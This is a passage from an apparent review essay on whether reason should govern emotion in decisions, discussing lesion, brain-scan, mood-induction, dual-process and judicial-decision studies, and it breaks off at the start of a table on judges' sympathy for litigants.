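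In *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Koenigs and Tranel (2007) had vmPFC patients play the Ultimatum Game with 22 proposers, who each offered a split of $10. The patients rejected the three most unfair splits, which left them with $3, $2 or $1, more often than the comparison groups did. So vmPFC damage made the supposedly emotional answer more common in this game, although it had made the supposedly rational answer more common in the moral dilemmas.

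"Less emotion, more reason" cannot explain both results, because it predicts that the patients would accept more of the unfair offers. An explanation based on emotion has to specify which emotions the patients lost and which they kept. Koenigs and colleagues argued that vmPFC damage weakens feelings of concern for others but also makes people short-tempered when provoked. On this account, a hypothetical stranger on a footbridge arouses little feeling in the patients, while a stingy offer made to them personally makes them angry.

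This explanation has some basis, since Schneider and Koenigs, in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2017), report both blunted feeling and poor tolerance of frustration among the usual effects of the damage. But it is easy to adjust after the fact, because if the patients had accepted more unfair offers, blunted emotion would have explained that too. Frith and Singer (2008), in *The role of social cognition in decision making*, conclude that a change in emotional responsiveness is not enough to explain such opposite results.

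The rejections may also have less to do with anger than it first seemed. According to the 2023 review, the patients reported normal levels of anger after unfair offers. In one study they rejected more offers than healthy people only when the money was an abstract sum to be received later, not when the cash was in front of them. This suggests that they had trouble feeling the value of $2 they could not see. Another study found that vmPFC patients accepted unfair offers more readily than healthy people, so it is uncertain how the damage usually affects the way people play the game.

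### What scans of the rejections show

Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, had already looked for the two sides of this decision in healthy brains. They scanned 19 people as they responded to offers to split $10. Each person received ten offers that they believed came from other people and ten identical offers from a computer. The volunteers accepted every even split and rejected many of the others. They rejected offers of $1 and $2 more often when they thought a person had made them, so they were not responding only to the amount of money.

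Unfair offers from people increased activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex and in the front of the insula, which researchers link to disgust, anger, pain and hunger. Volunteers with more activity in the right insula rejected more of the unfair offers (a correlation of 0.45). Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex did not predict acceptance by itself, but on average it was higher than insula activity before people accepted an unfair offer and lower before they rejected one. Sanfey and colleagues interpreted this as a competition between an emotional goal of resisting unfairness and a cognitive goal of making money. They warned that signal strengths from different parts of the brain are difficult to compare.

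The insula result fits earlier reports that low offers make people angry, but the rest of the interpretation assumes that the lateral prefrontal cortex drives the pursuit of money. Daria Knoch and colleagues at the University of Zurich came to the opposite view in 2006. When they disrupted the right lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses, people accepted more unfair offers, although they still considered them unfair. National Geographic's *The right side of fair play* describes the region as holding back selfish urges. On this account, people have an impulse to take the $2 and need self-control to turn it down.

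Other evidence favors Sanfey's view. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* reports that people who are better at stopping themselves from pressing a button accept unequal splits more often. Perhaps people use self-control either to accept unequal offers or to reject them, depending on whether they most want the money or the fairness. If so, the game does not set reason against emotion in the same way for everyone. It is also unclear whether accepting is the rational choice. A person who cares more about not rewarding unfairness than about $2 does what she most wants by rejecting the offer, and Hume would not have called that unreasonable.

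### One model, two patterns

Greene and Sanfey both explained choices as the result of a contest between different kinds of systems. Alternatively, people may make moral choices the way they make any other choice, by comparing two options until one is clearly ahead. Zhu, Ruff and colleagues published a test of this idea in *PLOS Biology* in October 2026. Their volunteers lay in a scanner and alternated between making moral choices about images and judging what they saw in the same images.

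The same sequential sampling model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, fitted both moral and perceptual choices. In this model, decisions take longer when the options are closely matched. The researchers used it to calculate the conflict in each choice, then looked for brain activity that rose or fell with that conflict. The patterns differed between moral and perceptual choices. In the temporoparietal junction, an area people use when thinking about what others have in mind, activity changed in opposite directions as conflict increased.

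The shared model is some evidence that explaining moral choices does not require a special contest between reason and emotion, since nobody thinks the two compete when people judge what is in an image. The evidence is not strong, because such models can fit many kinds of choice and could also describe a contest between a feeling and a calculation. The different patterns in the brain do not support the division either, because they separate moral choices from perceptual ones, and both may involve feeling and thought.

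### An argument for distrusting the refusal to push

In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), Singer argued that research like Greene's should change what we think about the footbridge. Greene made a similar case in "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul" (2008). Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People refuse to push the stranger because of an emotional response to harming someone up close.
2. We have this response because our ancestors lived in small groups, where people could harm each other only at close range. Nobody could kill by hitting a switch.
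3. It makes no moral difference whether a person kills with his hands or with a switch.
4. So the response follows a feature that does not matter, and we should not trust it.
5. The judgement that five deaths are worse than one does not depend on such a feature, so we can keep it.

The argument would apply to much more than trolley problems. Most of us feel that we must save a child drowning in front of us, but feel much less obliged to send money that would save a child overseas. If distance makes no moral difference, the weaker feeling about the distant child is also a poor guide. Singer and Greene are making an authority claim, because they hold that reasoning about consequences should overrule certain feelings, however strong.

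Berker replied that the neuroscience adds no support to this argument. Singer and Greene may distrust the refusal because it is emotional or because it evolved, but emotions can be accurate, and our ability to reason about consequences evolved too. Or they may distrust it because it responds to something morally irrelevant, in which case the argument depends entirely on step 3. A brain scan cannot show whether the difference between pushing and hitting a switch matters. We have to decide that by thinking about morality, and if we decide it does not matter, we can dismiss the refusal to push without knowing which parts of the brain produced it.

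Berker also argued that even if the refusal responds to something irrelevant, the utilitarian judgement may fail to respond to something relevant, such as the stranger's right not to be killed. Berker saw a minor role for neuroscience. If the same brain activity occurred during a moral judgement and an obvious mistake in logic, we would have a reason to check the judgement for a similar mistake.

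Greene answered in "Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality" (2014). He agreed that science alone cannot tell us what matters morally, but argued that we often do not know what our judgements depend on. Suppose research shows that juries are more likely to sentence a defendant to death because of his race. We already agree that race should not matter, but we need the research to learn that the sentences are unjust. Greene thinks experiments can likewise show that people's judgements about the footbridge depend on whether the killer uses muscular force. In one of his studies, about three in ten people approved of pushing the stranger by hand, while about six in ten approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by hitting a switch.

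This is a good answer to the charge that science is irrelevant, but the argument relies on a survey, so Greene could have made it without any brain scans. The experiments also make step 3 less convincing than it looks. Greene's later work suggests that muscular force matters to people mainly when the killer also *intends* the harm as part of the plan, and many people think intention is morally relevant. We could therefore correct for the effect of muscular force and still have some reason to refuse to drop the stranger through the trapdoor.

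Greene's second answer does not depend on step 3. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings work well for ordinary pictures because the manufacturer designed them for those conditions. Our gut responses likewise work well on problems that our genes, our culture or our own trial and error have prepared us for. When a problem is new to us in all three ways, Greene thinks it would take a "cognitive miracle" for a gut response to be right, so we should rely more on deliberate reasoning. Psychologists have found that an expert's intuitions need similar experience to be reliable.

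Greene's principle is plausible but harder to apply than it sounds. The footbridge case is unfamiliar because pushing a man would save five people, but pushing a man to his death is a very old kind of violence, and our reluctance to do it has been tested many times. Reasoning about a new problem can also go badly wrong, as when someone leaves out a consequence he has never come across. The principle does not single out emotion, since an unemotional habit would be just as untrustworthy on a new problem, and a feeling developed through long experience with similar problems would be worth taking into account.

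### Is emotion the right contrast?

Berker accepted Greene's account of the brain for the sake of argument, but the philosopher James Woodward disputed it. His "Emotion versus Cognition in Moral Decision-Making: A Dubious Dichotomy" (2016) argues that the areas Greene calls emotional do much of what we normally call thinking. The vmPFC, the amygdala and the insula take in information, learn from results, adjust to new circumstances and help work out what options are worth.

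Greene's definitions avoid part of this objection. Berker reports that Greene calls a process emotional if its representations motivate us directly and trigger automatic effects, and "cognitive" if its representations are neutral and leave us free to respond in different ways. An emotional process in this sense could still involve complicated calculation. But the definitions leave open whether the brain areas Greene lists as emotional do only this kind of processing, and Woodward's examples suggest that they don't.

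Woodward's objection matters most for the utilitarian answer. As Hume would have said, knowing that five is more than one does not move anybody to act. A person also has to care about the lives, and the brain has to represent how much they are worth. Amitai Shenhav and Greene (2010) scanned people as they judged whether to let one person die to save a group that varied in size and in its chance of being saved. Activity in areas including the vmPFC followed the expected number of lives saved, which is the size of the group multiplied by the chance of saving it. Damage to the vmPFC makes people more willing to sacrifice the one person, but these results suggest that the region cannot simply produce an emotional response that competes with calculation done elsewhere.

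Greene could give up the word "emotional" and keep the contrast between automatic and controlled processes. The experiment in which a second task slowed people's approvals supports that contrast, and his camera analogy depends only on it. But his argument would then show only that people should be slower to trust automatic responses to unfamiliar problems, not that reason should overrule emotion. Some emotional responses may also reflect what a person has learned about harm. Greene and Young (2020), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, describe the psychologist James Blair's proposal that psychopathy arises mainly from a fault in the amygdala, which people need for learning what leads to reward or punishment. If Blair is right, a child who feels bad when she makes another child cry is learning not to hurt people, and someone who never has that feeling may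 not learn this properly by reasoning alone.

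## Experiments that change feeling or thinking time

Studies of patients and brain scans often leave it unclear whether a feeling caused a choice or accompanied it. Experimenters can test this better by changing the feeling, or the time available to think, for randomly chosen participants. They have made people sad or angry before a decision, taught them to see a decision differently, and made them answer in a hurry.

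### A sad film and a set of pens

Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (2004), in *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*, told 199 people, mostly students, that they were taking part in two unrelated studies. In the first, each person watched one of three four-minute film clips, which showed the death of a boy's mentor, a man using a filthy toilet, or fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Those who saw either of the first two clips also wrote about how they would feel in that situation.

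The second study used a set of highlighter pens. Half the participants already had the set, and on each of 28 lines they chose between keeping it and trading it for a sum between $0.50 and $14. The rest had only seen the set, and chose between getting it and getting the same sums. The choice on one randomly picked line then took effect, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

Both halves were deciding whether to take home pens or cash. People who own a thing usually ask more for it than others would give up to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Those who had watched the fish showed this effect, with an average selling price of $4.80 and a "choice price" of $3.70 for those who did not own the pens. Sadness lowered the selling price and raised the choice price enough to reverse the effect. Disgust lowered both prices and removed the gap between them.

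Lerner and colleagues explain this with appraisal-tendency theory. According to the theory, an emotion brings with it a way of seeing things and a goal, and both outlast the event that caused the emotion. Sad people want to change their circumstances, which they can do by getting rid of something or acquiring something. Disgusted people want to expel what they have and take in nothing new.

A film about a death has no bearing on what pens are worth, so the experiment supports one modest part of the authority claim, that we should discount feelings unrelated to the decision. But the calm participants are not a good model of reason, because they showed the endowment effect, which economists regard as an anomaly. The disgusted participants priced the pens more consistently, but only because disgust happened to lower one price more than the other.

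The result doesn't fit the conflict claim well. No participant guessed that the film was supposed to affect the prices. Sadness seems to have changed how much people valued the pens without their noticing, so they felt no struggle and nothing prompted them to overrule the feeling.

### Fear and anger push in opposite directions

In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options, whereas angry people gave optimistic estimates and preferred risky ones. The angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Earlier research on mood had suggested that unpleasant feelings make people pessimistic about everything. Their theory is that fear involves a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, while anger involves a sense of certainty and control.

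Lerner and other colleagues tested the idea on a national sample of 973 Americans about two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some participants read and wrote things that made them angry about the attacks, while others read and wrote things that made them afraid. The angry participants thought further attacks less likely than the frightened ones did. They also supported tougher policies, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003). The emotions affected estimates of everyday risks too, such as catching flu.

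This finding makes it difficult to say what "emotion" does to judgement in general, and Dixon's history of the word gives us reason to distrust such general statements. It also creates a problem for the conflict claim. If someone has worked out that a gamble is worth taking, fear will push them away from it and anger will push them towards it. If they have worked out that the gamble is a bad one, fear will push them towards the reasoned choice and anger away from it. Whatever reasoning recommends, one of these two emotions is likely to push the same way.

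This agreement is only a weak reason to trust anger, since an angry person would probably favor the gamble even if the odds were poor. To decide well, a person therefore has to find out whether the situation is as uncertain as fear makes it seem or as controllable as anger makes it seem, rather than simply favor one emotion over the other.

*Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking in the gain frame* reports a similar contrast in an experiment on the framing effect. People who had just seen fearful faces chose the sure gain more often, so the wording affected them more than usual. After seeing angry faces, people gambled more on gains, and the wording made no detectable difference. The second result is hard to interpret, because an angry face is a threat and may have frightened people instead of angering them.

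### What happened when others repeated the experiments

The effect of sadness on prices has some further support. Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, showed 111 students a sad film or a nature documentary, then offered them a choice between a water bottle and various sums of money. The average choice price was $6.42 after the sad film and $5.35 after the documentary. Giving people popcorn during the film, in case it consoled them, had no detectable effect on the prices.

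The difference is 0.40 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen sad participant would have a higher price than a randomly chosen neutral one about 61 percent of the time. Combining this study with the original gave an estimate of 0.43, with a plausible range from 0.12 (a trivial effect) to 0.77 (a large one). Garg and colleagues call the effect robust, which is too strong for two small studies that share an author. They also did not repeat the selling half of the experiment, so they could not test whether sadness reverses the endowment effect.

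The evidence on fear and anger is less settled. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendić and Feldman repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's experiments with 780 Americans online, following a plan that reviewers had approved in advance. Peer Community in Registered Reports titled its assessment *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*. The three experiments compared people who are generally fearful with people who are generally angry, so the replication tests whether emotional temperament is related to judgements of risk, not whether making someone angry changes their judgement.

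Some effects have disappeared when experiments were repeated. Earlier studies suggested that disgust makes people behave less ethically. In *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, Kugler, Noussair and Hatch repeated three of these experiments with 1,239 participants, using three ways of causing disgust and three measures of unethical behaviour. They found no effect in any of them.

The best-known example of feeling distorting a moral choice is probably the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more to help one particular person than many anonymous ones. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) gave people $5 for filling in a survey and then asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who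 read both gave $1.43. The usual explanation is that people feel much more sympathy for a particular child than for victims described by statistics.

In another experiment, the researchers told people about the effect before asking for money. People then gave less to Rokia but no more to the statistical victims, so reflection made their giving more consistent by reducing it. This is a difficulty for Singer and Greene, who hope that reasoning will extend our concern to distant strangers.

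The effect is doubtful, though. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley put the average correlation at only 0.05. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman reanalysed those studies and found signs of publication bias. They also ran a version of Small's experiment with about 1,000 people and found no difference in donations between the victims. Those donations were hypothetical, whereas Small's participants gave real money, so the results are not directly comparable. But an effect as large and general as textbooks suggest should have appeared with hypothetical donations too.

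A related claim is that people with strong feelings about something notice whether it is at stake but neglect how much of it there is. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich (2004), people who saw pictures of pandas offered about as much to save one as to save four, while people who saw the pandas as dots offered more for four than for one. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the research, with mixed results. The part that held up compared payment in music books, which people have feelings about, with payment in cash. The value of the payment mattered less for the books, but the effect explained about 1 percent of the variation in answers, down from 2 percent in the original.

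On this evidence, feelings from an unrelated source can sometimes shift a choice, but usually by much less than the first experiments suggested. That weakens the most common argument for putting reason in charge, that passing moods constantly push our decisions off course. The evidence has little bearing on feelings that the decision itself causes, such as an investor's dread of taking a loss, which may be much stronger than sadness caused by a film.

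### Thinking like a trader

Peter Sokol-Hessner, Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues (2009) changed how people approached their decisions. Participants made a long series of choices between a sure amount and a gamble. The researchers told them to treat some choices as if each were the only one, and to approach others like a professional trader who takes risks every day and doesn't mind an occasional loss as long as the whole portfolio does well.

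To measure the effect, the researchers fitted a model to each person's choices:

value of winning x dollars = xᵖ

value of losing x dollars = −λ × xᵖ

The number λ measures loss aversion. If λ is 1, a loss weighs as much as a gain of the same size. The number p measures how quickly extra dollars lose their appeal, and so captures a general dislike of risk. Take the even chance of winning $200 or losing $150 that most people turn down. With p set to 1 for simplicity, it is worth

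(½ × 200) − (½ × λ × 150)

For someone with a λ of 2 this comes to −50, so she refuses. If her λ falls to 1.2 it comes to +10, and she accepts.

Thinking like a trader lowered λ in most participants but did not detectably change p. In a second experiment, the researchers recorded skin conductance. People who sweated more per dollar lost than per dollar won were more loss averse, and those who reduced their loss aversion by thinking like a trader sweated less over losses. This fits De Martino's finding that two patients without a working amygdala showed no loss aversion.

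The trader instruction gave people a different argument as well as a calmer attitude, so the result doesn't show that they reasoned their way out of a fear. One gamble on these terms leaves you worse off half the time, but if you take 100 of them, the chance of ending up with less than you started with is only about 7 percent. Someone who sees the series as a whole therefore has a good reason to accept more gambles, whatever she feels. She may sweat less because she has understood this, or she may accept more gambles because she is calmer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a single instruction changed both the argument and the attitude.

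This ambiguity matters for the claim that reason and emotion conflict. If thought can change what a person feels about losing, and not merely hold the feeling back, then reason is influencing emotion in this case rather than conflicting with it. Descartes's soldier does something similar when he calls up thoughts about the safety of defence. Two findings also suggest such influence. Richards and colleagues found that, among real investors, habitual reappraisers were less prone to sell winners and keep losers. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* reports that mentally distancing oneself changes the relationship between fear and risk taking.

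Support for the authority claim is more qualified. Thinking like a trader is good advice for someone making many small bets with known odds, but bad advice for someone betting her house once, because she has no other bets to offset a loss. *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior* distinguishes the emotions people feel while deciding from those they expect to feel afterwards, and points out that even a perfectly calculating investor can take the expected emotions into account. If a loss would make someone miserable for a year, her reluctance to risk it may be sensible.

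### Who is good at changing their feelings?

If reason controls emotion through the prefrontal cortex, people whose prefrontal cortex is more active during reappraisal should be better at calming themselves. *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations of large-scale activation patterns* describes a standard scanner task for testing this. A cue tells the volunteer either to look at the next picture or to reappraise it. An unpleasant picture appears for up to eight seconds, and the volunteer then rates how she feels. The difference between her ratings in the two conditions measures how much reappraisal helped.

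A review of 52 such scan studies, *Neural underpinnings of individual differences in emotion regulation* (2024), reported that people's success at regulating their emotions, and their answers to questionnaires about it, correlated with activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex. But most studies in this field are small. Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues (*Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, *Nature*, 2026) preregistered their analysis and combined 40 datasets with up to 2,175 people. They looked at three common measures of reappraisal ability: questionnaires, the change in ratings, and the fall in amygdala activity.

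The three measures hardly agreed with each other:

| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Change in ratings and fall in amygdala activity | 0.08 |
| Questionnaires and change in ratings | 0.05 |
| Questionnaires and fall in amygdala activity | 0.01 |

Only the first correlation was statistically significant, and a single study would need 1,105 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. None of the three measures had the expected relationship with activity in the prefrontal networks that earlier research had linked to regulation. A whole-brain search found no region where more activity was associated with more relief. People who felt more relief had slightly less activity in areas involved in movement and attention, but only when one large dataset from the first Covid outbreak was left out.

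These results don't show that the prefrontal cortex is irrelevant to reappraisal. A region can be necessary for everyone without being more active in people who do the task better. Sicorello and colleagues also found that scans are poorly suited to comparing people. Someone with a strong response in one region tends to have strong responses everywhere, perhaps because of differences in blood vessels. People with more amygdala activity during reappraisal also had more activity in the control networks, although they should have had less if activity in one falls as activity in the other rises. By contrast, only 7 to 8 percent of the variation in the ratings was between people, and the rest was between pictures rated by the same person.

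The more damaging result for the brain claim is that the control networks became more active when people simply looked at an upsetting picture, not only when they tried to feel better about it. Their activity rose by 0.22 standard deviations for looking and a further 0.37 for reappraising, or by 0.18 and a further 0.08 without the Covid dataset. So the networks that are supposed to restrain emotion also take part in producing it. Reappraisal left the amygdala's activity almost unchanged. *Spatiotemporal Dissociation of Human Amygdala Response to Negative Affect* (Wager, 2026) likewise reports that reappraisal made people feel better without reliably changing the amygdala's response, in data from 358 people.

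Ke Bo and colleagues had reported a tidier picture in 2024. Using data from samples of 182 and 176 people, they sorted brain regions into four systems according to whether the regions were active when people looked at unpleasant pictures, when they reappraised them, or both. One system, at the front of the prefrontal cortex, was active only during reappraisal, and a second, wider network was active in both conditions. A third, mostly deep in the brain and including the amygdala, responded to unpleasant pictures but was unaffected by reappraisal. Reappraisal reduced activity only in the fourth, towards the back of the brain.

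This is the best candidate so far for a part of the brain that does something like ruling over emotion. Most of the findings from Bo's team are compatible with the consortium's, because Bo's team mainly compared conditions within the same people, while the consortium compared different people. The two sets of results also agree about the shared network and the amygdala. But Bo and colleagues reported that activity in their four systems varied with how well people reappraised, and the consortium, with about six times as many people, found no such link in the prefrontal cortex. Bo's volunteers came from studies at the University of Pittsburgh, two of which also contributed to the consortium, so the two results are not wholly independent.

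*Rethinking the link between cognitive control and emotion regulation* (Schulze, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) combined studies that measured how people handle their emotions and how well they do on tests of cognitive control, such as updating what one holds in mind, stopping an automatic response and shifting between tasks. The analysis of reappraisal covered 70 studies with 10,524 people. People with better control reappraised more often and more successfully, and they ruminated and worried less. But all the notable correlations were below 0.15, so differences in control accounted for less than about 2 percent (0.15 squared) of the differences in how people handled their feelings. Shifting between tasks was unrelated to emotion regulation, and hiding one's feelings was unrelated to cognitive control.

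If reason were a strong general faculty that governed the emotions, these correlations should have been larger. In *A Massive Brain-Scan Study Just Complicated a Popular Theory About Emotional Control* (Öz, 2026), Sicorello offers an explanation using the example of comforting a friend after a breakup. The friend can think hard about a new way of seeing things, but it will help only if it means something to her. If that is right, finding the right thought matters more than how strong a thinker someone is. Reason may still deserve authority over emotion, but it would work mostly by persuasion, and how easily people are persuaded would depend on the person and the subject.

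### First answers and second thoughts

Experimenters can test the dual-process picture, in which a fast answer comes first and slow thinking then corrects it, by asking people the same question twice. In the two-response method, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011, people give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2017) made the first stage stricter by having participants answer before a short deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little working memory for anything else.

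In many of the problems, logic and belief lead to different answers. One example is the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, since cows also need water and are not flowers. The usual explanation is that people first accept the argument because they believe its conclusion, and that those who reject it have taken time to think.

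Each person's two answers can be both wrong, both right, wrong then right, or right then wrong. Only a change from wrong to right is a correction. Suppose that out of 100 pairs of answers, 60 are wrong both times, 30 are right both times, 7 go from wrong to right and 3 go from right to wrong. Then 37 final answers are right, and 30 of them (81 percent) were right from the start. Bago and De Neys found that in the large majority of cases where the final answer was right, the first one had been right too.

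They found a weaker version of the same result with a problem that writers on fast and slow thinking often use. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is five cents. Across seven studies, many of the people who eventually got it right had already answered correctly under the deadline.

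Bago and De Neys also ran experiments with moral dilemmas like the footbridge, where Greene's theory predicts that people approve of sacrificing one person only after reasoning has overcome their first reaction. Most of those who approved after reflection had already approved in their immediate response. This counts against the idea that people typically reach the utilitarian answer by correcting their first reaction. It also fits Greene's own observation that some volunteers gave the utilitarian answer faster than the other one.

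Most people got the bat-and-ball problem wrong both times, so first answers are not generally good. People who were right immediately had probably learned the relevant arithmetic or logic so well that they no longer needed to work it out, as Evans's account of automatic responses allows. Matthieu Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) found that people with greater cognitive capacity did better mainly because they had better first answers, and much less because they corrected bad ones. A sceptic can argue that a few seconds is enough for some quick deliberation, even with dots to remember, and it is hard to see how any experiment could rule this out completely.

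In these studies, people who gave the tempting wrong answer were often less confident than people answering a similar problem with no trap in it, even in their first answers. De Neys takes this as a sign that two intuitions, one based on belief and one on logic, were already competing before anyone had time to deliberate. If so, people can feel torn between two impulses, and the feeling doesn't show that thinking has come into conflict with impulse. People also often use deliberation to check or justify an answer they already have, whether or not it is right, which differs from the role the authority claim gives it.

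Hurrying people, or giving them a second task, has had less reliable effects on which choices they make. David Rand, Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that people gave more to a common pool when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait. They concluded that our first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes us more selfish. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments. Among people who kept to the time limits, the hurried ones gave about ten percentage points more. But about two thirds of the hurried group had missed the deadline, and when the researchers included everyone, the difference disappeared. The people who decided within ten seconds were probably more cooperative to begin with, or understood the game differently, so the original method had measured differences between people rather than the effect of hurrying them.

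Kessler and Meier (2014) similarly failed to reproduce an earlier study's large effect on charitable giving. That study had given people a demanding mental task to test how deliberation affects donations. Kessler and Meier used the same procedure and the same pool of volunteers, and came to suspect that the result depended on where the study came in a session of unrelated experiments. Findings like these give little support to the popular ideas that reflection makes people better or that it makes them calculating.

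### Are there two types of thinking?

Experiments with deadlines assume that fast thinking has other features, such as being effortless and automatic. David Melnikoff and John Bargh attacked this assumption in "The Mythical Number Two" (2018). Writers who divide thinking into two types usually say that one type is unconscious, unintended, efficient and hard to control, and that the other is the opposite. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown that these features go together, and that many ordinary processes mix them. A skilled typist intends to type and can stop whenever she likes, as in the second type, but she types with little effort and is unaware of most of her finger movements, as in the first.

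If a mental process can have or lack each of four features, 16 combinations are possible. According to a two-type theory, only two of these should be common. To support the theory, researchers would have to measure all four features across a wide range of mental processes and show that the processes cluster around those two combinations. Melnikoff and Bargh point out that researchers have not done this.

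Evans and Stanovich had already answered this objection in their 2013 paper, and they repeated their answer in a reply to Melnikoff and Bargh, written with De Neys, Thompson and Gordon Pennycook. They accept that the features don't always occur together. They argue that speed, lack of effort and the other features are typical of Type 1 thinking, but that its only defining feature is that it doesn't depend on working memory. A slow process that doesn't depend on working memory is therefore not a counterexample. As evidence for the distinction, they note that a second mental task disrupts some answers much more than others, and that the answers it disrupts are often the ones that people with more working memory tend to give.

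The defence succeeds, but if autonomy alone defines Type 1 thinking, knowing that a response is autonomous doesn't tell us whether it is also fast, biased or emotional. Researchers have to establish each of these separately. Melnikoff and Bargh can fairly answer that dividing processes by one feature gives us a useful label and not a discovery about how the mind is built, since we could equally well divide them by speed or by whether we are conscious of them.

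The narrow version of dual-process theory is almost neutral on the division between reason and emotion, because an autonomous response, like a fast one, may or may not be emotional. So even if there are two types of thinking, it doesn't follow that they usually conflict or that the slower one should decide. Programmes that train young people to slow down before reacting depend on the more specific assumption that, in certain situations, the first response is usually wrong and the person already knows a better one.

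## Observations of judges, traders and other professionals

Most people in the laboratory experiments made decisions about pens, water bottles or a few dollars. Judges and traders have years of practice, and their decisions can keep a prisoner in jail or get a trader fired. Researchers can seldom control what these professionals feel, so they usually infer it from circumstances such as a football result or the time since lunch.

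### Parole hearings before and after lunch

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges who headed parole boards. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each, and stopped for a late-morning snack and again for lunch. The judges granted about 65 percent of prisoners' requests at the start of each session and nearly none by the end. After each meal, the rate returned to about 65 percent.

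Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges tire as they make one decision after another, and then choose the easiest option, which is to leave the prisoner where he is. But they did not measure tiredness, hunger or mood, so even if the pattern is real, we don't know that a feeling caused it.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in 2011 that the order of the cases was not random. They interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session. Such prisoners are less likely to get parole whenever the board hears them. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

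Scheduling could also produce the pattern. Approvals took 7.4 minutes on average and refusals 5.2, and a judge who wants lunch may avoid starting a case that looks long. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who does this but otherwise decides every case on its merits. With five minutes left, only 12 percent of the cases that would end in approval still fit into the session, against 46 percent of those that would end in refusal. If 36 of every 100 prisoners deserve approval, the approval rate among the cases that still fit is

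(0.12 × 36) ÷ (0.12 × 36 + 0.46 × 64) ≈ 0.13

The postponed cases then open the next session and raise its approval rate. This explanation requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. When Glöckner simulated a judge without this foresight, the drop shrank to roughly 15 percent. Even that drop appeared only because he discarded the last 5 percent of the data from each session, as the original study had, and assumed a slight correlation between successive rulings.

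Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected 804 more parole rulings from the same setting and found that approvals fell from about 60 percent to about 30 percent over a session. Fewer prisoners had lawyers later in a session, but the decline remained after the researchers allowed for this. It also remained when they excluded the last five minutes of every session. Cases at the start of a session were not longer than those at the end, as they should have been if judges were saving long cases for the next session. This is not an independent replication, because two of the four researchers had worked on the 2011 study and the data come from the same boards. Still, the results make it likely that a prisoner's place in the queue affected his chances, though by much less than the famous figures suggest.

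### Sentences after a football upset

Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, looked for an event that would upset judges but was unrelated to their cases. They chose surprise losses by the Louisiana State University (LSU) football team, whose home games drew about 92,500 people on average. Between 1996 and 2012 the team lost 14 Saturday games that bookmakers had expected it to win by at least four points. Using records of 9,234 first-time juvenile offenders and 209 judges, they compared the sentences given in the working weeks after these losses with those from other weeks of the season.

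After an unexpected LSU loss, sentences were about 32 days longer, or 6 percent of the 514-day average, with a wide margin of error of about 6 to 58 days. Unexpected wins, losses in games that bookmakers had expected to be close, and the results of other college teams had no detectable effect. The increase was larger among judges who had been undergraduates at LSU, and it fell mainly on Black defendants. Surprise losses did not affect whether judges chose custody or probation.

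It is hard to see why judges who graduated from LSU would react more strongly unless the loss had upset them, and a hangover is an unlikely explanation because the effect lasted all week. However, the evidence comes from only 14 games, and nobody asked the judges how they felt. It is still some of the better evidence that incidental emotion, which usually has small effects in the laboratory, can influence trained people making serious decisions. Like the people who watched the sad film, the judges probably did not notice the influence.

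### Litigants whom judges like

A judge's feelings about the people in court are harder to classify, because some of those feelings are relevant. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, gave sitting judges at training conferences short written cases to decide. Each judge saw one of two versions, chosen at random, which posed the same legal question and differed mainly in how likeable one party was.

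In one case, 491 judges decided whether a Peruvian man who had pasted a fake American visa into his genuine passport had forged an identification card. Of those who read that he was a father trying to pay for his daughter's liver transplant, 44 percent said yes, compared with 60 percent of those who read that a drug cartel had sent him to hunt down a thief.

The other cases mostly gave similar results:

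| Question | Sympathetic version | Unsympathetic version |
|---|---|---|
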